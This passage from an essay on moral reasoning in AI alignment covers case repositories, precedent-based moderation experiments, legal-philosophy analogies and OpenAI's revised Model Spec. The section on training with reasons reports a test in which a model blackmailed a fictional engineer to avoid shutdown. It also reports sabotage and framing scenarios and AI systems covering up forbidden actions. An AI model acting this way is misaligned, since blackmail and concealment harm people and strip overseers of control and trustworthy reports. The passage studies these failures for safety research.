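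### Building a repository of cases

General rules often give little help when values conflict, so Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed adding a collection of judged cases to the constitution. They worked out the process for people who ask an AI system for legal advice:

1. **Seed cases.** They collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data and shows advertisements asks what his legal strategy should be.
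2. **Dimensions from experts.** Twenty legal experts met in six small workshops and discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate. The options included a refusal, general advice, specific advice and a follow-up question. The experts also named the features that influenced their choices, such as whether children play the games and whether the advertisers collect data too.
3. **Generated variants.** GPT-4 rewrote the cases along one dimension at a time. In one version of the games case the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it independently, and in a third they share it with the company.
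4. **Public judgments.** Online workers rate from 1 to 5 how appropriate each kind of answer is and how likely it is to harm the person asking or anyone else with the same question. They can also correct the cases.

The third step is close to Hurley's use of invented cases, where we change one feature and keep the rest. If ratings change when the advertisers share their data, then sharing probably matters to the public and not only to lawyers. But GPT-4 also changed the wording, so the company is "popular" in one version, "successful" in another and "prominent" in the third. This is a flaw because wording alone can change a verdict, as it did with ETHICS.

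Feng and colleagues think a case makes a poor precedent if people have no firm view about it. Rawls's 1951 procedure left out such cases too. Cases on which people have firm but opposite views are harder to handle, since the average of their ratings may match nobody's opinion.

The workers judge what kind of answer a model should give, and people often agree on that more easily than on the answer itself. People who disagree about the brother could agree that a model should ask the doctor whether the sister has had time to tell him herself. Sunstein would approve of this, but the doctor may eventually need advice about what to do if the sister still refuses to tell him.

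### Precedents against guidelines

Chen and Zhang (2023), two members of the same group, tested in *Case Law Grounding* whether past cases guide decisions better than written rules do. They used comments from three Reddit forums, where the decision was whether to keep or remove a comment, and social media posts that people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. They recruited 35 people from the forums and 60 others for the toxicity ratings. All 60 had seen toxic posts before, and those in one of their two groups had also been targets of such posts.

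Some participants read the existing guidelines and then decided. The others saw the 15 past cases that a program found closest in meaning to the new one, and marked which were good precedents. The outcomes of the marked cases determined the decision. Chen and Zhang also had language models follow both procedures. They counted a decision as accurate if it matched the one on record for that group.

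| Group whose decisions they tried to match | Gain from precedents, people | Gain from precedents, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters who had been targets | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Toxicity raters who had not | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Games forum | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Forum for judging personal quarrels | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |

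The participants who marked precedents also gave a final decision of their own, which did not have to follow those precedents. In the first four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with the guidelines. People did better when they had to accept the outcomes of the cases they had called relevant, perhaps because their own opinions otherwise influenced their decisions. Dworkin had a similar worry about officials and their special intuitions.

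The forum for quarrels was again the exception, with free decisions 20 points more accurate than those made with the guidelines. Chen and Zhang suspect that this forum's lenient moderation explains the difference, but they didn't have enough evidence to check. They also found no ideal number of past cases. Accuracy stopped improving after about three cases for one group and five for another, but was still rising at ten for the games forum.

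These gains are large, but the experiment was small, and some of the results for people were barely statistically significant. The gains also depend on how good the guidelines were. A forum's moderators may follow habits that nobody has written down, and clearer rules might have closed part of the gap. More importantly, a decision counted as accurate if it matched the group's past decisions, so the method would reproduce a group's prejudices as faithfully as its better judgments.

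### Dworkin for constitutions and Sunstein for cases

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judges and language models face the same problem, because both have to extend what they have learned from the past to situations nobody foresaw. He pairs constitutional training with Dworkin and case-based methods with Sunstein. (He discloses that since writing the article he has begun working with the researchers behind the two case-based projects.)

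In Caputo's simplified picture, a judge looks for patterns in precedents much as a model learns patterns from its training data. If several rules fit the precedents equally well, as in Dworkin's discussion of Mrs McLoughlin's claim for shock, the judge chooses among them by appealing to values such as justice. Alignment does something similar for a model. Developers train it to refuse a request for an anthrax recipe, even if the recipe is the most likely continuation.

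The analogy between training data and precedent is rather loose. A court with the authority to do so decided each precedent, whereas the original training data mixes careful judgments with insults and lies. Nobody is treated unfairly if a model ignores an insult in that data. The raters' rankings are more like precedents, since the raters were at least deciding how a model should answer.

Constitutional training only partly resembles Dworkin's account of judging. It uses written principles to produce decisions, whereas Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, starts with decisions and works out which principles would justify them. The training is closer to how Dworkin thought judges should apply the abstract clauses of the United States Constitution. A judge has to find the best understanding of "equal protection", much as a model that must choose the less harmful answer has to work out what counts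 as harm. But Dworkin's judge also has to make her understanding fit past decisions. Written principles alone don't require this, so a model could interpret "harm" one way for doctors and another for lawyers without anyone noticing.

Sunstein's account fits the case-based methods better, though it fits some more closely than others. The participants in Chen and Zhang's experiment marked whether a past case applied but didn't have to explain why, so they needed even less theory than the hospital committee that agreed to warn the threatened woman. The experts in the legal workshops named the features that mattered, which gives a model's developers something like Sunstein's narrow reasons. Using variants goes further and resembles Hurley's search for the circumstances in which one reason outweighs another.

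The pairing is still useful because it shows that developers who rely on a constitution need decided cases to test how a model interprets it, and that developers who rely on cases need some account of which similarities between cases matter. Caputo wants developers to pay more attention to how rules and cases work together.

### Reflective equilibrium with a fixed constitution

Brophy thinks that developers have come close to wide reflective equilibrium without intending to. They start with messy human judgments, filter them, propose principles to organise them, test the results and repeat. But he thinks constitutional training lacks an essential part of the method, revision in both directions, because it changes a model's answers to fit the constitution without revising the constitution in return.

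This is true of a single round of training, but companies do rewrite their principles between models. The company's staff are then the ones looking for an equilibrium, and they adjust the model. Brophy's proposal is most useful as advice to them. If testers find an answer that follows the constitution but still seems clearly wrong, the staff should ask whether the principle is at fault before they train the answer away. He also hopes that open revision would make the process more legitimate, which matters because careful people can reach different equilibria.

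Brophy's reply to that last problem is less convincing. He suggests comparing rival equilibria by their explanatory power, scope and simplicity, as scientists compare theories. But in Freivogel's simulations, the weight given to such criteria helped determine which equilibrium people reached, so two companies that weighted the criteria differently could each rate their own equilibrium higher.

He also presents MedEthEx as an example of hand-coded principles and blames hand-coding for rigidity, but MedEthEx learned its rule from four judged cases. Its rigidity came from the fixed list of duties and the scores that ethicists gave it. A system that learns from cases can therefore still be rigid if nobody can revise the terms used to describe the cases.

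### Moderate answers

A model that has learned from many people may give a balanced answer to almost any moral question. Neuman worries that such an answer can hide how people's judgments form separate groups, based on values that can't be reconciled. He has not measured this effect, but preference training could plausibly produce it.

Suppose 100 raters rank three answers to the doctor whose patient still refuses to let her tell the brother: "tell him", "keep silent" and "weigh everything carefully and seek advice".

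| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Tell him | Seek advice | Keep silent |
| 40 | Keep silent | Seek advice | Tell him |
| 10 | Seek advice | Tell him | Keep silent |
| 10 | Seek advice | Keep silent | Tell him |

"Seek advice" beats each of the other answers by 60 votes to 40, so a reward model that predicts these rankings will give it the highest score. Yet 80 of the 100 raters preferred a definite answer. A developer who saw only the language model's reply might conclude that people agree about the case.

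This differs from the agreements Sunstein recommends, because most people here accept the moderate answer only as a second best. The moderate answer may still be good advice for a doctor who has time to consult somebody, but it doesn't help one who has already done so.

Neuman wants models to describe the rival positions and their consequences accurately. That would avoid the false impression of agreement, though it wouldn't show which position is right. He also suggests comparing a model's answers to the same dilemmas before and after alignment training. If the answers become much more alike, the training has probably produced some of the apparent consensus. Another of his tests uses imaginary groups called the Orins, Belans and Taves. If a model changes its verdict when these names are replaced with familiar ethnic or religious ones and everyone's circumstances stay the same, it is responding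 to the names.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

In a 2025 test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three such tests in *Teaching Claude Why* to find out which training carries over to new situations. In the blackmail test, an AI agent that can read a company's email learns that one of the people about to decommission it is having an affair. In the other two, the agent can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

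They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, further training on different sets of examples. The table shows how often each version misbehaved, averaged over the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the AI resists | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar temptations, which the AI resists while reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
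| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The AI does the right thing in every example in both sets, so the sets differ mainly in how much the AI explains. To get the fuller explanations, the researchers instructed a model to take its ethical obligations seriously, recorded its answers, and removed the instructions before training.

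We might expect this from underdetermination. Ten thousand examples of an AI resisting temptation fit "don't harm people to protect yourself", but they also fit "don't do whatever this kind of email seems to invite". An answer that explains why blackmail is wrong fits the second principle much less well. But Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work, so this explanation is only plausible.

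The advice examples were much less like the tests. In them, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice without acting itself. Training on these examples matched the result of training on the largest set of temptations similar to the tests, with about one twenty-eighth of the material. It also produced the best overall score on a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour. Training on similar temptations had improved scores on the three tests without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, so a company that relied on the tests would have thought its model much safer than it was.

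The examples of advice worked well only after a model had used written principles to improve the answers. In the last step of preparing each conversation, Claude rewrote the answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no further training.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large collection of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe. They may have partly learned to describe a character without fully adopting it.

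Training against tests can improve behavior beyond those tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Variety probably helps. Kutasov and colleagues likewise got faster improvement when they added tools and more varied instructions to ordinary training conversations, even though the tools weren't useful in those conversations.

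Even so, Anthropic has not solved the problem for its newest models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a model's explanation of an action is becoming weaker evidence of what led to it. This makes it harder to tell whether a model trained on reasons acts on them.

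All of these experiments concern settled cases. Hardly anyone thinks an AI system may blackmail an engineer, and the experiments tested whether a model would extend that judgment to new situations. They don't show that a model trained on reasons would be right about a case people disagree about.

### Judgment where instructions run out

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the purpose as good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't address, within the limits of human intent and oversight. The company dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and organised the rest around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

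- **Faithfulness to human intent:** understand what people are trying to do and help them do it.
- **Harm minimisation:** respect firm safety limits and consider the foreseeable effects of an action.
- **Honesty and transparency:** be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of.
- **Human agency:** strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
- **Care:** attend to the circumstances of everyone affected and follow the relevant social and professional norms.

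If a doctor asks a model to help her write to the brother against his sister's wishes, these values conflict. Faithfulness to the doctor's intent favours helping her, and so does human agency, since the brother needs the facts to make a choice about his health. Care applies to the sister too, and professional norms usually protect her secrets. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, but that doesn't settle how much the doctor owes her patient. The list gives reasons of the kind Hurley began with, but the model still needs a view about how they fit together.

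Well-chosen examples could help to show how to weigh harm against human agency. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do in hard cases. The cases of the threatened woman, the employer and the curious neighbour have the same problem, because they fit Principles A and B equally well. Easy examples can still expose a model that has badly misunderstood a value. But to show the weighting, OpenAI would have to include cases where harm and agency conflict, and some users would reject whatever verdict it gave.

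Better examples might not be enough either. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully follow the updated Model Spec and is looking for training methods that would help them absorb its principles.

Training on verdicts alone, as with ETHICS and Delphi, now looks like a poor way to teach a model what to do in unfamiliar situations. But Kutasov and colleagues' results also count against Queloz's claim that a model depends entirely on its data to cover the full range of values. Training a model on advice about other people's dilemmas changed what it did in a dilemma of its own, so a model can extend moral judgments to some new situations if its examples include reasons.

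Two companies could train the same model on the same settled verdicts about medical secrets but give different reasons for them. One explains each verdict by Principle A, and the other by Principle B, which allows a breach of confidence only when the patient is the source of the danger. If the training works, both models will give all the settled verdicts. When someone asks about the brother, the first model will probably favour telling him and the second will favour silence, because each company has already chosen between the principles.
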